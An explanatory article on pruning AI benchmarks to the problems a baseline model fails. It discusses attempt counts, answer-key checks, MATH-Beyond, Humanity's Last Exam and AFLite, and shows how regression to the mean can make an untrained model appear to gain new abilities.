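# Pruning benchmarks to the problems a baseline fails, and selecting models on what remains

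## What it means to keep only the problems a baseline fails

A benchmark is a collection of problems with a way of marking the answers, which AI developers use to compare models. Pruning a benchmark here means discarding the problems that an existing model, the baseline, already solves and keeping those it gets wrong. Pruning can also mean removing problems that are broken or impossible. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which coding agents repair 500 real software faults, by paying professional developers to audit a larger collection and releasing a cautious selection from it. Pruning to a baseline's failures involves no such audit, since the only criterion is whether the baseline got the problem wrong.

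The work runs in a cycle.

1. A team runs the baseline on the whole pool of problems and marks its answers.
2. The team keeps the problems that the baseline failed. The rule for what counts as failing (one wrong attempt, say, or five out of five) is the screen, and the problems that survive it are the hard set.
3. The team scores candidates on the hard set. A candidate may be a new model, or the old model with a new prompt or new tools.
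4. The team promotes one candidate, usually the best scorer, to replace the system in use, which is the incumbent.
5. The team may then prune again with the newly promoted system as the baseline.

The baseline and the incumbent are often the same system, but they don't have to be. Steps 2 and 4 both select based on scores, and much of the trouble arises because scores are partly luck.

### Why teams discard solved problems

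The usual reason for pruning a benchmark is saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest score observed. For each of 60 text benchmarks, the paper compared the score gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap, and it classified 29 of the 60 as highly or very highly saturated.

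That count depends heavily on how the uncertainty is computed. Akhtar and colleagues first shrink each test to the square root of its size, to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating. When they used the full size instead, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although the ordering from least to most saturated barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). Their index also measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other, so a benchmark where the top five models all score about 30 percent would count as saturated too. Discarding the problems those models solve would help little. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation isn't always bad, because if the test was valid, it may just mean that models can now do the task.

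*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) re-analysed the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. In September 2024, the scores of the ten best agents (models that act through tools) spanned 19.2 points and fell into three statistically distinct tiers. By September 2026, the top ten scores spanned 3.6 points and formed one tier. The largest gap between agents with adjacent ranks was 1.4 points, while a gap had to be about 6.3 points for the statistical test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

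Dong and colleagues describe a harder version of the benchmark as the usual remedy, and discarding solved problems is about the easiest way to make one, since nobody has to write new problems. They doubt this remedy because the top ten agents together solved 91 percent of the tasks, well above what any of them managed alone, so the benchmark had not hit a ceiling. They blame much of the problem on pass/fail marking, which doesn't record how well an agent did.

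On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests where each run has a contest score as well as a pass or fail, moving the pass mark from the median human to the contest winner split the ten best recent models into two tiers. But 89 percent of the older models then scored zero on every task. This suggests that a higher pass mark shifts the range of ability a test can distinguish without widening it. Pruning removes tasks and keeps the pass mark on the remaining ones the same, so the result applies only by analogy, but a hard set built from one model's failures also distinguishes models only within a narrow range of ability.

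Another argument for harder problems is that fewer of them are needed to detect the same proportional reduction in errors. A rise from 80 to 81 percent and a rise from 98 to 98.1 percent both remove a twentieth of the remaining errors. Bowman and Dahl (2021) estimate in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a few thousand examples are enough to detect the first rise, but that the second needs two orders of magnitude more. A binomial calculation suggests that the second needs only about twelve times as many examples, which is still more than most teams can write. A difference ten times smaller would need a hundred times the data if nothing else changed, but scores near the ceiling also vary less.

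Then there is money. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, collected the measured cost of running three frontier models once through SWE-bench Verified: $715, $760 and $935. One pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a related set of 517 tasks, cost up to $2,270. A team tuning an agent may repeat such runs dozens of times in a development cycle. If a baseline solves 80 percent of SWE-bench Verified, keeping its failures leaves 100 tasks, and a $760 pass falls to about $152, provided the failed tasks cost no more than average to run. (They may well cost more, if agents struggle longest with what they cannot do.)

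Saving money does not require keeping only the problems a baseline fails, though. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports cutting the number of tasks by 44 to 70 percent by keeping those of medium difficulty, which discards the hardest problems as well as the easiest.

### Three settings

Public benchmarks are the most visible case. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, because existing benchmarks had become saturated. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, only questions that frontier models failed to answer correctly went on to human review.

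Laboratories do something similar with tests that outsiders never see in full. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, gives scores on "Production Benchmarks". OpenAI's older tests had become relatively saturated, so it built these around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. OpenAI has also said that its general policy is to keep making its safety evaluations harder and to move on from any that models pass perfectly.

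The newest setting is the automated loop, in which a system proposes changes to itself and keeps those that score better. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies loops that rewrite an agent's harness, meaning everything around the model: its prompts, tools, memory and control code. In each round, the loop runs the incumbent harness on a fixed group of tasks. A language model then reads a summary of the results and proposes edited harnesses, which the loop scores on the same tasks. The best of these replaces the incumbent unless the incumbent scored higher. The loops in the paper use ordinary task suites rather than hard sets, so they illustrate steps 3 and 4 of the cycle but not the pruning. A team could, however, give such a loop only the tasks the starting system fails, to reduce the compute each round needs.

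### Attempts, marks and sets

A language model normally chooses its words with some randomness, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Its solve rate on a problem is the probability that it answers correctly in one attempt. A team cannot observe this probability directly, but can estimate it as the share of successful attempts among a handful. A single attempt gives the poorest estimate, because the result can only be 0 or 1, even if the model's solve rate is 0.5.

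An attempt can fail because of limits on time or memory, as well as randomness in the wording. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed attempts at the default time limit were timeouts. A longer limit closed a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4. A screen run at the default limit would have kept some problems because the baseline was slow.

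Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For a single problem with solve rate p, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. In practice p is unknown. With n recorded attempts of which c were correct, the standard estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

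where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the record are all wrong. Pass@k bears directly on pruning: a screen that gives the baseline k attempts and keeps only what it fails every time keeps exactly the problems that pass@k counts as unsolved.

Marking a response right or wrong requires an answer key, which is a reference answer or a test. For an arithmetic problem, the key is a number. For a coding task, it is usually a set of automatic tests derived from the author's own solution, and these tests are software that may have bugs.

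The selection set is the group of problems whose scores a team uses to choose which candidate to promote. In the pruning cycle, this is the hard set. A held-out set contains problems the team never uses for screening, selection or feedback, so its score can show whether an improvement carries over to other problems.

Xia and colleagues tested existing methods on a benchmark of legal work, with 120 tasks for selection and 40 held out. One method, Meta-Harness, raised the score on the selection tasks from 89.4 to 93.0, a gain of 3.6 points, and on the held-out tasks from 86.9 to 89.2, a gain of 2.3. Its average held-out gain across three quite different benchmarks was 0.9 points. The starting system already scored 2.5 points higher on the selection tasks than on the held-out tasks, so comparing the gains is more informative than comparing the raw scores. With only 40 held-out tasks, the 1.3-point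 difference between the gains could be noise.

### An example pool

Real benchmarks never reveal their solve rates, so worked arithmetic needs an invented one. Take a pool of 1,000 problems with the following make-up.

| Problems | Baseline's solve rate | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 475 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 70, valid but beyond the baseline | 0 | 0 |
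| 30, with a wrong answer key | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 in all | | 595 |

The baseline's expected score is 59.5 percent. A perfect model would get 97 percent, because no answer is ever marked correct on the 30 problems with faulty keys. With ten attempts per problem, the baseline's expected score (pass@10) rises to 83.0 percent.

The baseline's total score is fairly steady from run to run. If attempts are independent, its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) over all the problems, which comes to 9.6 problems, or about one percentage point. The marks on individual problems are less steady. Two runs of the unchanged baseline would disagree on about 184 of the 1,000 problems, including 100 of those with solve rate 0.5, about 36 of those at 0.1, and 47 or 48 of the supposedly easy ones. Pruning relies on these individual marks, which can be an undependable guide to which problems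 the model fails even when the benchmark's average is dependable.

Pruning the pool increases a better candidate's lead in points, but most of the increase is a change of scale. Suppose, unrealistically, that a team knew the solve rates and removed exactly the 500 easy problems. The baseline's expected score would fall to 120 out of 500, or 24 percent. A candidate that solves 50 more of the harder problems on average, and does no better on the easy ones, would lead by 5 points on the full pool and by 10 on the pruned one. But the noise in a single run would also grow, from 0.96 points to 1.65, so the lead would be only about a sixth larger relative to the noise.

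Pruning would help more in a pool with a larger share of easy problems, but the more certain benefit in this example is that each run uses about half as much compute.

### History: adversarial filtering and Dynabench

Before today's agents, researchers in language understanding called this practice adversarial filtering. Bowman and Dahl define it as building a dataset from candidate examples that one or more models fail to label correctly. Bowman and Dahl trace it through work by Paperno and colleagues in 2016 and Zellers and colleagues in 2018 to two projects in 2020.

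Saturation was also the motive for screening whole tasks in 2019. GLUE, a collection of language tasks that its creators in 2018 thought were beyond the methods of the day, had saturated within a year. The organisers of its successor, SuperGLUE, invited task submissions but had to reject most of them because BERT, a leading model of the time, already matched or beat a majority vote of human crowdworkers. By 2021, Bowman and Dahl report, models had effectively saturated all eight of the tasks that had given BERT trouble.

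Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into an ongoing platform, *Dynabench*. People wrote examples intended to fool a target model, other people checked that the examples were valid, and a stronger model became the target in the next round. The platform opened with four tasks, including judging whether one sentence follows from another. The first three rounds of that task came from an existing dataset, Adversarial NLI. Models that scored above 90 percent on ordinary versions of the task could not exceed 50 percent on the second and third rounds. Each example cost about a dollar to write and check, compared with 50 to 64 cents for the older datasets, and Kiela and colleagues expected the price to rise as models became harder to fool.

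Bowman and Dahl argued early on that collecting a model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark, and they preferred larger, harder and better-checked tests built without an adversary. Kiela and colleagues also worried that models might improve on the latest round while forgetting what earlier rounds had tested. They advised scoring models on both every round and good static tests, since it would be "a bad idea to throw away old tests" just because new ones exist.

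Benchmark builders still screen problems against a baseline, but they now often use existing problems instead of having people write new ones. *MATH-Beyond* (2025), for instance, set out to find mathematics problems that open models fail to solve even in 1,024 tries.

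## Choosing the baseline, the number of attempts and how many models must fail

A benchmark builder who keeps only the problems a baseline fails must still find a pool of problems, choose one or more baseline models, and decide how many attempts each model gets, how many successes to allow, and when to check the answer keys. These choices can change the size of the resulting hard set severalfold, and they also change what a good score on it means.

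### The source pool

The easiest pool of problems to obtain is a published dataset, which comes with an answer key, but models may have trained on it. If the baseline has memorised an answer, it passes the problem and the screen drops it, which does little harm. The greater risk is that a candidate trained on different data may have memorised answers to the problems that remain. For this reason, *MATH-Beyond* did not use NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems that some of its models had seen in training.

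They also rejected DeepMath-103K, on the grounds that small models solve its problems within a few attempts. But *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) found nearly 11,800 problems in that dataset that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a much larger model, solved in fewer than 5 percent of 128 attempts. Some of those failures may come from a cap on response length. Even so, a dataset that looks too easy on average can contain many hard problems, and a builder won't know how many until they run the baseline on it.

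New questions avoid the memorisation problem but cost more. Humanity's Last Exam used a $500,000 prize pool to attract nearly 1,000 expert contributors, according to Epoch AI. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, to add to a set of 544 elementary prompts. People who write questions to beat a model will tend to find that model's quirks, unlike the writers of an older dataset, who had no particular model in mind.

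### One baseline or a panel

If a team will use the hard set to decide whether a candidate replaces one incumbent, that incumbent is the natural baseline. A replacement has room to do better on the problems the incumbent fails, and the team pays to run only one model to build the set.

A public benchmark that ranks many models has more reason to use a panel, because problems that one model fails may be much easier for a model with different weaknesses. Labiad and colleagues evaluated models on problems that Qwen2.5-32B had failed in all 128 attempts. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from another family, solved 6.2 percent of them in a single attempt. A builder who uses a panel must also choose how many of its models have to fail a problem for it to be kept. Requiring only one failure keeps the union of the models' failures, and requiring all of them to fail keeps the intersection.

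The baseline's settings matter, as does the choice of model. Developers can restrict a language model to its most likely wordings or let it vary them more. Labiad and colleagues re-examined a method in which one model suggests ideas and another uses them to answer. The original experiment had compared the method with a baseline at restrictive settings. When Labiad and colleagues allowed more variation in both the method and the baseline, the method did slightly worse in 24 of 25 pairings of models. Screening problems at restrictive settings would be a similar mistake, because it would keep problems that the same model could solve at other settings.

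### How many attempts

No run of failures proves that a model can't solve a problem. If its solve rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance equals 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The bound is about 2.3 percent after 128 failed attempts and about 0.29 percent after 1,024. If the model's solve rate were above the bound, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of failing every time.

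The table below gives the bound for several numbers of attempts, and the number of problems expected to remain from the example pool of 1,000 when the screen keeps only those the baseline fails every time.

| Failed attempts in a row | 95% upper bound on solve rate | Survivors with solve rate 0.95 | With 0.5 | With 0.1 | Never solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 25 | 100 | 180 | 100 | 405 |
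| 8 | 31% | 0 | 1 | 86 | 100 | 187 |
| 32 | 8.9% | 0 | 0 | 7 | 100 | 107 |
| 128 | 2.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

After one attempt, 405 problems survive, and the baseline solves 125 of them at least half the time. Eight attempts remove nearly all of these 125. Going from 8 attempts to 32 mostly removes problems that the baseline solves one time in ten. A builder may not want this, because such problems are real weaknesses if users will give the system only one try. The stricter screen is more useful for testing whether a new system can do something the old one almost never does. No number of attempts will remove the 30 problems with wrong answer keys.

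The number of runs need not rise in proportion to the number of attempts allowed per problem. Giving the baseline 32 attempts at each of the 1,000 problems takes 32,000 runs. If the team moves on from a problem as soon as the baseline solves it, the expected number falls to about 6,060, and more than half of those runs go to the 100 problems that the baseline never solves.

The 95 percent figure applies only to a problem that the builder picked before seeing any results, whereas screening selects problems because of their results. Suppose a pool contains 10,000 problems, each with a solve rate of 3 percent. The baseline would fail all 128 attempts on about 203 of them, and all of those would have a solve rate above the 2.3 percent bound. How many survivors are really out of the baseline's reach therefore depends on the mix of problems in the pool. Labiad and colleagues give a similar warning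 about their own set, where the unchanged baseline solved some problems when they ran it again.

### Where to put the cut-off

A builder can also keep problems that the baseline solves in a few of its attempts. In the example pool, allowing at most one success in eight attempts keeps about 270 problems, compared with 187 if none are allowed.

Labiad and colleagues used different cut-offs for training and evaluation. They trained a small model to suggest ideas to an unchanged Qwen2.5-32B, rewarding the small model when its ideas led to correct answers. For training, they kept problems that Qwen2.5-32B solved less than 5 percent of the time, or at most 6 times in 128 attempts. If every problem had been hopeless, the small model would seldom have earned a reward to learn from. For evaluation, they set aside 1,000 other problems that Qwen2.5-32B never solved in 128 attempts. They excluded easier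 problems because, at a solve rate of 0.1, the baseline would almost certainly solve a problem at least once in 128 attempts, leaving nothing for the suggestions to improve.

In another experiment, for each of five Qwen2.5 models, they kept the problems from the MATH test set, a collection of competition problems, that the model failed in all 100 attempts. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, left 493 problems, and the 7-billion model left 185. The counts for the 14-billion and 32-billion models were only slightly lower, at 176 and 178. Larger models may share these weaknesses, but it may also be impossible to get any answer to some of the remaining problems marked correct.

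Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, use a very different rule. They give nine models 40 attempts at each problem and keep it if at least one model succeeds between 20 and 80 percent of the time. They rely on the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, in which a model of ability θ passes a problem of difficulty β with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

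Under this formula, one attempt at a problem with solve rate p gives p(1 − p) information about θ. That is 0.25 at a solve rate of 0.5 and about 0.01 at a solve rate of 0.01, so one attempt at the first problem gives about as much information as 25 attempts at the second.

Wang and colleagues look at each model separately because the panel's average pass rate can be misleading. If eight models always pass a problem and the ninth always fails it, the average is 89 percent. A filter that accepts averages from 5 to 95 percent would keep the problem, although each model's own pass rate is either 0 or 100 percent.

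Using only the baseline, their band would keep about 208 problems from the example pool: the 200 with solve rate 0.5, and about 8 of those with solve rate 0.1 that land in the band by chance. It would remove all 30 problems with wrong keys, because the baseline never passes them, but also the 70 valid problems the baseline can't solve. The band may well be the better choice for comparing an incumbent with a slightly better candidate. Such a candidate will also fail most of the problems that the incumbent never solves, so a set made only of those would hardly separate the two. The zero-success rule makes more sense for a builder who expects large jumps in ability and wants the set to last.

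### Checking the answer keys

Checking answer keys before the screen means checking all 1,000 problems in the example pool, compared with 187 after an eight-attempt screen. When checking requires a human expert, this difference is usually enough reason to screen first.

Checking the answer keys before screening prevents a wrong key from making a correct answer count as a failure. But if the team stores the baseline's responses, it can mark them again after correcting a key, with little extra work, and then drop the problems the baseline had solved. A late check will still miss a problem that belonged in the hard set if its wrong key happened to match the baseline's wrong answer, because the screen will already have discarded it.

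A check by stronger models costs less than one by people, so a builder can run it after a quick screen and before an expensive one.

### From 53,682 problems to 41

*MATH-Beyond* does this to test whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, lets a small model solve problems that its earlier version could not solve in any reasonable number of tries. A problem that the earlier version solves one time in fifty is too easy for that test.

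| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Two public mathematics datasets | 53,682 |
| Format filters | 34,515 |
| 16-attempt pre-screen, random sampling, answer check, removal of copies | 184 |
| At least one of 21 models fails all 1,024 attempts | 181 |
| All 11 base models fail all 1,024 attempts | 41 |

The format filters deal with faults in the software that marks answers. Some programs read only the first answer a model writes, some reject a correct list of numbers because its order differs from the key, and others reject the letter C when the key says "C)1000". The builders avoided many of these faults by keeping only whole-number answers and dropping multiple-choice questions. They also dropped questions that refer to a figure or contain Chinese characters.

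Running 21 models 1,024 times on each of the remaining 34,515 problems would have taken about 742 million responses. The builders instead gave one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B, 16 attempts at each problem and kept those it failed every time. They then took a random sample of these failed problems, so the final count is a poor guide to how many the original datasets contain.

To check the answers, the builders next had two stronger models, o4-mini-high and GPT-5-Mini, try each problem twice. They kept a problem only if at least one of the models reproduced the answer in the key. After they removed exact copies of problems from standard tests, 184 problems remained.

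This check removes most problems with wrong keys, but it also removes valid problems that neither stronger model can solve, which limits how hard the benchmark can be. In the example pool, if a stronger model could solve 40 of the 70 valid problems that the baseline fails, the check would remove the other 30 along with the 30 that have wrong keys. This limit does little harm here because the benchmark is for models of up to 8 billion parameters. A laboratory testing its best model couldn't build a hard set this way, because the check would remove the problems that no current model solves.

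The main screen then required about four million responses (184 problems, 21 models, 1,024 attempts each). Eleven were base models, which researchers commonly use as starting points for further training, and the other ten were mostly further-trained versions. The pre-screening model, one of the eleven, had failed each of the 184 problems in all 16 earlier attempts, but it solved 85 of them when given 1,024 attempts. This is not very surprising, because 16 straight failures rule out only solve rates above about 17 percent.

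Even 1,024 attempts is only a practical stopping point. The share of problems solved keeps rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each additional 64 attempts adds less on average, but more attempts would presumably have removed a few more problems. The limits on response length also differed. OLMo-7B could write at most 2,048 tokens (word fragments) per response, while most of the other models could write up to 32,768. OLMo-7B failed the most problems, 158, and its short limit may have contributed.

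The union set contains the 181 problems that at least one of the 21 models failed in every attempt. It gives every model in the panel something to improve on, but its size depends largely on the weakest models, since OLMo-7B's failures alone make up most of it. A high score on the union is therefore weak evidence of new ability. Qwen3-8B, also in the panel, had already solved all but 52 of the 181.

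The builders recommend measuring progress over a particular starting model using only the problems it failed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-1.5B failed 115. Three models that other teams trained from it with reinforcement learning solved between 5 and 10 percent of these within 1,024 attempts. Under the benchmark, each of these solutions counts as an expansion of what the starting model could do, although a fresh run of the starting model would probably have found a few of them too.

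The **intersection** set contains the 41 problems that all 11 base models failed, so a candidate can't score well on it just by matching another base model. Adding models to the panel can shrink the set but never enlarge it, and 13 problems remain when all 21 models must fail. Each of the 41 problems is worth 2.4 points, so small faults in the set can noticeably change a score. A random sample of ten problems published by the builders includes one problem twice, with human-difficulty ratings of 6.0 and 4.5.

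The intersection is also much larger than it would be if the models failed independently. Multiplying the 11 base models' failure rates on the 184 problems gives an expected overlap of about two problems, but the observed overlap is 41. Part of the difference arises because some problems are harder for every model. Another likely reason is that eight of the 11 models are Qwen models or derive from one. A builder whose panel already has four models from one family would probably learn more by adding a model from a different developer than by adding a fifth from that family.

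### A screen followed by human review

At the frontier, no stronger model can confirm the answers, so people have to do it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) screened questions before contributors could submit them, and about 13,000 of about 70,000 attempted submissions passed. Graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback, and organisers and expert reviewers made the final decisions. Besides the 2,500 public questions, the organisers keep a private set to detect overfitting.

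Unlike the answer check in MATH-Beyond, this process can keep a question that no existing model can answer. However, the quality of the answer keys depends on the reviewers, who did not catch every error.

Screening before submission also gives contributors competing for a prize a reason to revise a question until the models fail, and a revision can make a question more confusing without making it more demanding. The exam's multiple-choice questions raise a separate problem because models can answer them correctly by chance. If five models pick independently and at random among five options, all five miss only about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33). A rule that requires every model to fail would then discard about two-thirds of these questions, even though no model could answer them except by chance.

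Leading models scored poorly on the exam when it appeared. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam among its legacy tests. The firm, which publishes model comparisons, uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its current index. This version has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge.

### Removing what simple classifiers can predict

A model may pass a problem because of an accident in how people wrote the dataset, and a benchmark builder may want to remove those problems in particular. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, trained RoBERTa, a leading language model of the time, on only the second sentence of each pair. It still chose the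 right label 72 percent of the time, so the wording of that sentence must often reveal the label.

Their paper analyses AFLite, an algorithm that removes examples with predictable labels. First, the builder trains a language model on a small sample of the dataset, sets that sample aside, and uses the model to convert each remaining example into a list of numbers called its features. The algorithm then works as follows.

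1. Split the remaining examples at random into a training part of fixed size and a test part.
2. Train a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict labels from the features in the training part. Record its predictions on the test part.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 for m random splits.
4. Give each example a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions for it divided by the number of all predictions for it. If an example lands in the test part 40 times and the classifiers get it right 38 times, its score is 0.95.
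5. Delete the k examples with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than k reach a threshold τ.
6. Return to step 1 with what is left. Stop when fewer than k examples reach the threshold, or when the dataset has shrunk to a target size.

Repeating the filtering matters because deleting examples changes which patterns remain useful for prediction. On SNLI, repeated filtering with features from RoBERTa reduced that model's accuracy from 92.6 to 62.6 percent. A single round with one model that left the same number of examples reduced it only to 72.1 percent. The smaller training set, cut from 550,000 examples to 92,000, explains little of the drop, since RoBERTa still reached 88.3 percent with a random subset of that size.

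Le Bras and colleagues also tried filtering with features from an older, weaker model, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 78.9 percent. A weak filter can therefore make a test harder for a stronger model, though not as hard as filtering with the stronger model's own features would.

There is some evidence that AFLite removes misleading shortcuts as well as easy examples. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a more lightly filtered version of SNLI and tested it on HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that rely on superficial overlap between the two sentences in each example. On one part of HANS, accuracy rose from 28 percent with the full training data to 46 percent with the filtered data. Other tests showed a mix of small gains and small losses.

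AFLite needs thousands of examples that share a few fixed labels, so it wouldn't work on a few hundred coding tasks or on mathematics problems with free-form answers. It also can't distinguish questions that can be solved by a shortcut from questions that are genuinely easy. Human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1 to 77.8 percent after the strictest filtering, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may have removed some genuinely easy examples.

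## Why an unchanged baseline scores better the second time

If a screen keeps only the problems a baseline got wrong, the baseline's recorded score on them is zero. On a second run, the unchanged baseline will usually score above zero. It can't solve some of the problems, but it can sometimes solve others that it happened to miss the first time, and it probably won't miss all of those again. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of results picked for being extreme to be less extreme on a second measurement.

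In the example pool of 1,000 problems, 405 remain after a one-attempt screen. On a fresh attempt, the baseline should solve about 24 of the 25 remaining problems with a solve rate of 0.95, 50 of the 100 at 0.5 and 18 of the 180 at 0.1, for a total of 92, or 22.7 percent of the hard set. A candidate identical to the baseline would seem to have gained almost 23 points. Even a candidate whose solve rate was a fifth lower on every problem would score about 18 percent.

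On the full pool, the baseline's gains on a second run would be cancelled out by losses, because it would also fail about 92 of the 595 problems it had solved. The screen removes those 595 problems, so the second score counts the gains but not the losses.

Giving the baseline more attempts during the screen helps, but how much depends on how many attempts each system gets afterwards.

| Failed attempts in the screen | Survivors | Solved by the same baseline in one fresh attempt | Solved at least once in an equal number of fresh attempts |
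|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 405 | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| 8 | 187 | 4.8% | 26.7% |
| 32 | 107 | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| 128 | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For a problem with solve rate p, the chance that the baseline fails n attempts and then succeeds at least once in the next n is

(1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n).

This chance peaks at one quarter, when p is about 0.69/n. With 128 attempts, it is highest for problems the baseline solves about once in 185 tries, and with 1,024 attempts, about once in 1,500. The example pool contains no such problems, so the example's last row shows zero, but a real pool may well have some.

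Summed over the pool, the formula gives the number of extra problems the baseline would have solved if the screen had allowed twice as many attempts. If doubling the attempts would have solved more problems, a second run of the unchanged baseline will too.

### MATH-Beyond's expansion rate

*MATH-Beyond* calls a problem set "zero-baseline" if the starting model failed every problem in it within a fixed number of attempts, k. It defines the expansion rate as the share of problems that the starting model fails in all k attempts and the trained model solves in at least one of k. On a zero-baseline set, the starting model's recorded score is zero, so every problem the trained model solves counts as an expansion by definition, and the expansion rate equals the trained model's pass@k. The paper calls a positive rate an "unambiguous readout of genuine boundary expansion".

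That would follow if the starting model had no real chance of solving any of the problems, but 1,024 failures can't establish this. Pass@k grows roughly with the logarithm of k and shows only early signs of levelling off, so each doubling of attempts adds about the same number of solved problems. A second run of 1,024 attempts doubles the total, so the unchanged starting model should solve a few. The builders tell users to run the starting model first and expect it to score nearly zero, but their formula for a zero-baseline set doesn't subtract that score.

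This effect matters more when the gain is small. The three models trained with reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 6, 9 and 11 of the 115 problems it failed. Skywork-OR1-7B, trained in a similar way from a 7-billion-parameter model, solved 21 of 99. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, solved 66 of 112 and 77 of 116. Luck could explain a fair part of a gain of six problems, but it is unlikely to explain much of the Qwen3 results.

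A set containing only the starting model's failures also can't show how many problems a model stopped solving after training. These losses can be calculated from the builders' counts for all 181 problems in the union set. The model that gained 6 problems failed 33 of the 66 that its starting model had solved. The other two gained 9 and 11 problems and lost 31 and 38, respectively. Some of these losses must be luck too, but luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the training probably made the models less likely to find rare solutions.

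The one-success rule remains in use. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) counts a problem as newly solved if the trained model gets at least one of 256 attempts right and the starting model gets none. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) calls the equivalent category "support expansion". Both also count the problems that only the starting model solves. This is a useful check, because the two counts would be equal on average if training had not changed the model.

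*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that every language model gives any correct answer some probability, so calling a problem "unsolved" is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. It still suggests that its method creates new abilities, partly because only the trained model solved three of the problems. It also reports that the starting model assigns low probability to the trained model's solutions. This is better evidence than the three solved problems, although the starting model might reach the same answers with different wording.

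### An untrained model that appears to improve

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the expansion rate of a model that had not been trained between the two measurements. They ran Qwen3-8B 128 times on each of 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, then did the same again without changing the model. It failed 25 problems in all 128 attempts of the first run. In the second run it solved 7 of those 25, for an expansion rate of 28 percent.

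Each of the seven successes was a single correct answer in 128 attempts. One problem is to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has a particular property. In a typical failed attempt, the model divided by 32,767 instead of 32,768, apparently because it left out the empty set. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to this slip alone, but the numerator in the failed attempt they print is also wrong. One attempt in the second run was fully correct. A version of the model trained on a stronger model's solutions answered the same problem correctly in 49 of 128 attempts. The one-success rule counts both results as expansions.

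One fix is to require two correct answers, which would lower the frozen model's rate from 7 in 25 to zero, but that zero comes from only one pair of runs. The study evaluated the untrained model eleven times, because every training experiment began with a new evaluation. Using each evaluation as the "before" and each of the others as the "after" gives 110 comparisons, in which any expansion is false.

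| Correct answers required out of 128 | Rate in the original pair | Pooled rate over 110 comparisons (95% interval) | Highest rate in any comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 17.6% (14.5–20.6%) | 36.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.8% (3.8–7.8%) | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0% | 2.3% (0.9–3.8%) | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.3% (0.0–0.9%) | 4.0% |

Only a threshold of five correct answers brings the false rate close to zero, and it would also miss many small but real improvements. The right threshold varies with the benchmark. On a sample of 200 problems from MATH-500, another set of competition problems, requiring two correct answers left a false rate of 12.8 percent, while requiring three reduced it to zero.

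Xu and colleagues tested the statistic on AIME with 128 attempts, not on MATH-Beyond's own problems with 1,024. Subtracting 17.6 percent from MATH-Beyond's published rates would be wrong, because the false rate depends on how many problems have very low solve rates. Anyone who kept the result of each attempt could get a rough estimate of the false rate without running the model again, by splitting the starting model's 1,024 attempts in half and counting the problems it failed in one half and solved in the other. The count would have to include problems the model solved, because those that survived the screen have no successes in either half.

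### Greedy decoding does not remove the luck

Results can change between runs even with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next word fragment and should, in principle, give the same response every time. Xu and colleagues found that an untrained model changed its result on 15 of 200 MATH-500 problems between two greedy runs. It appeared to lose nine problems and gain six.

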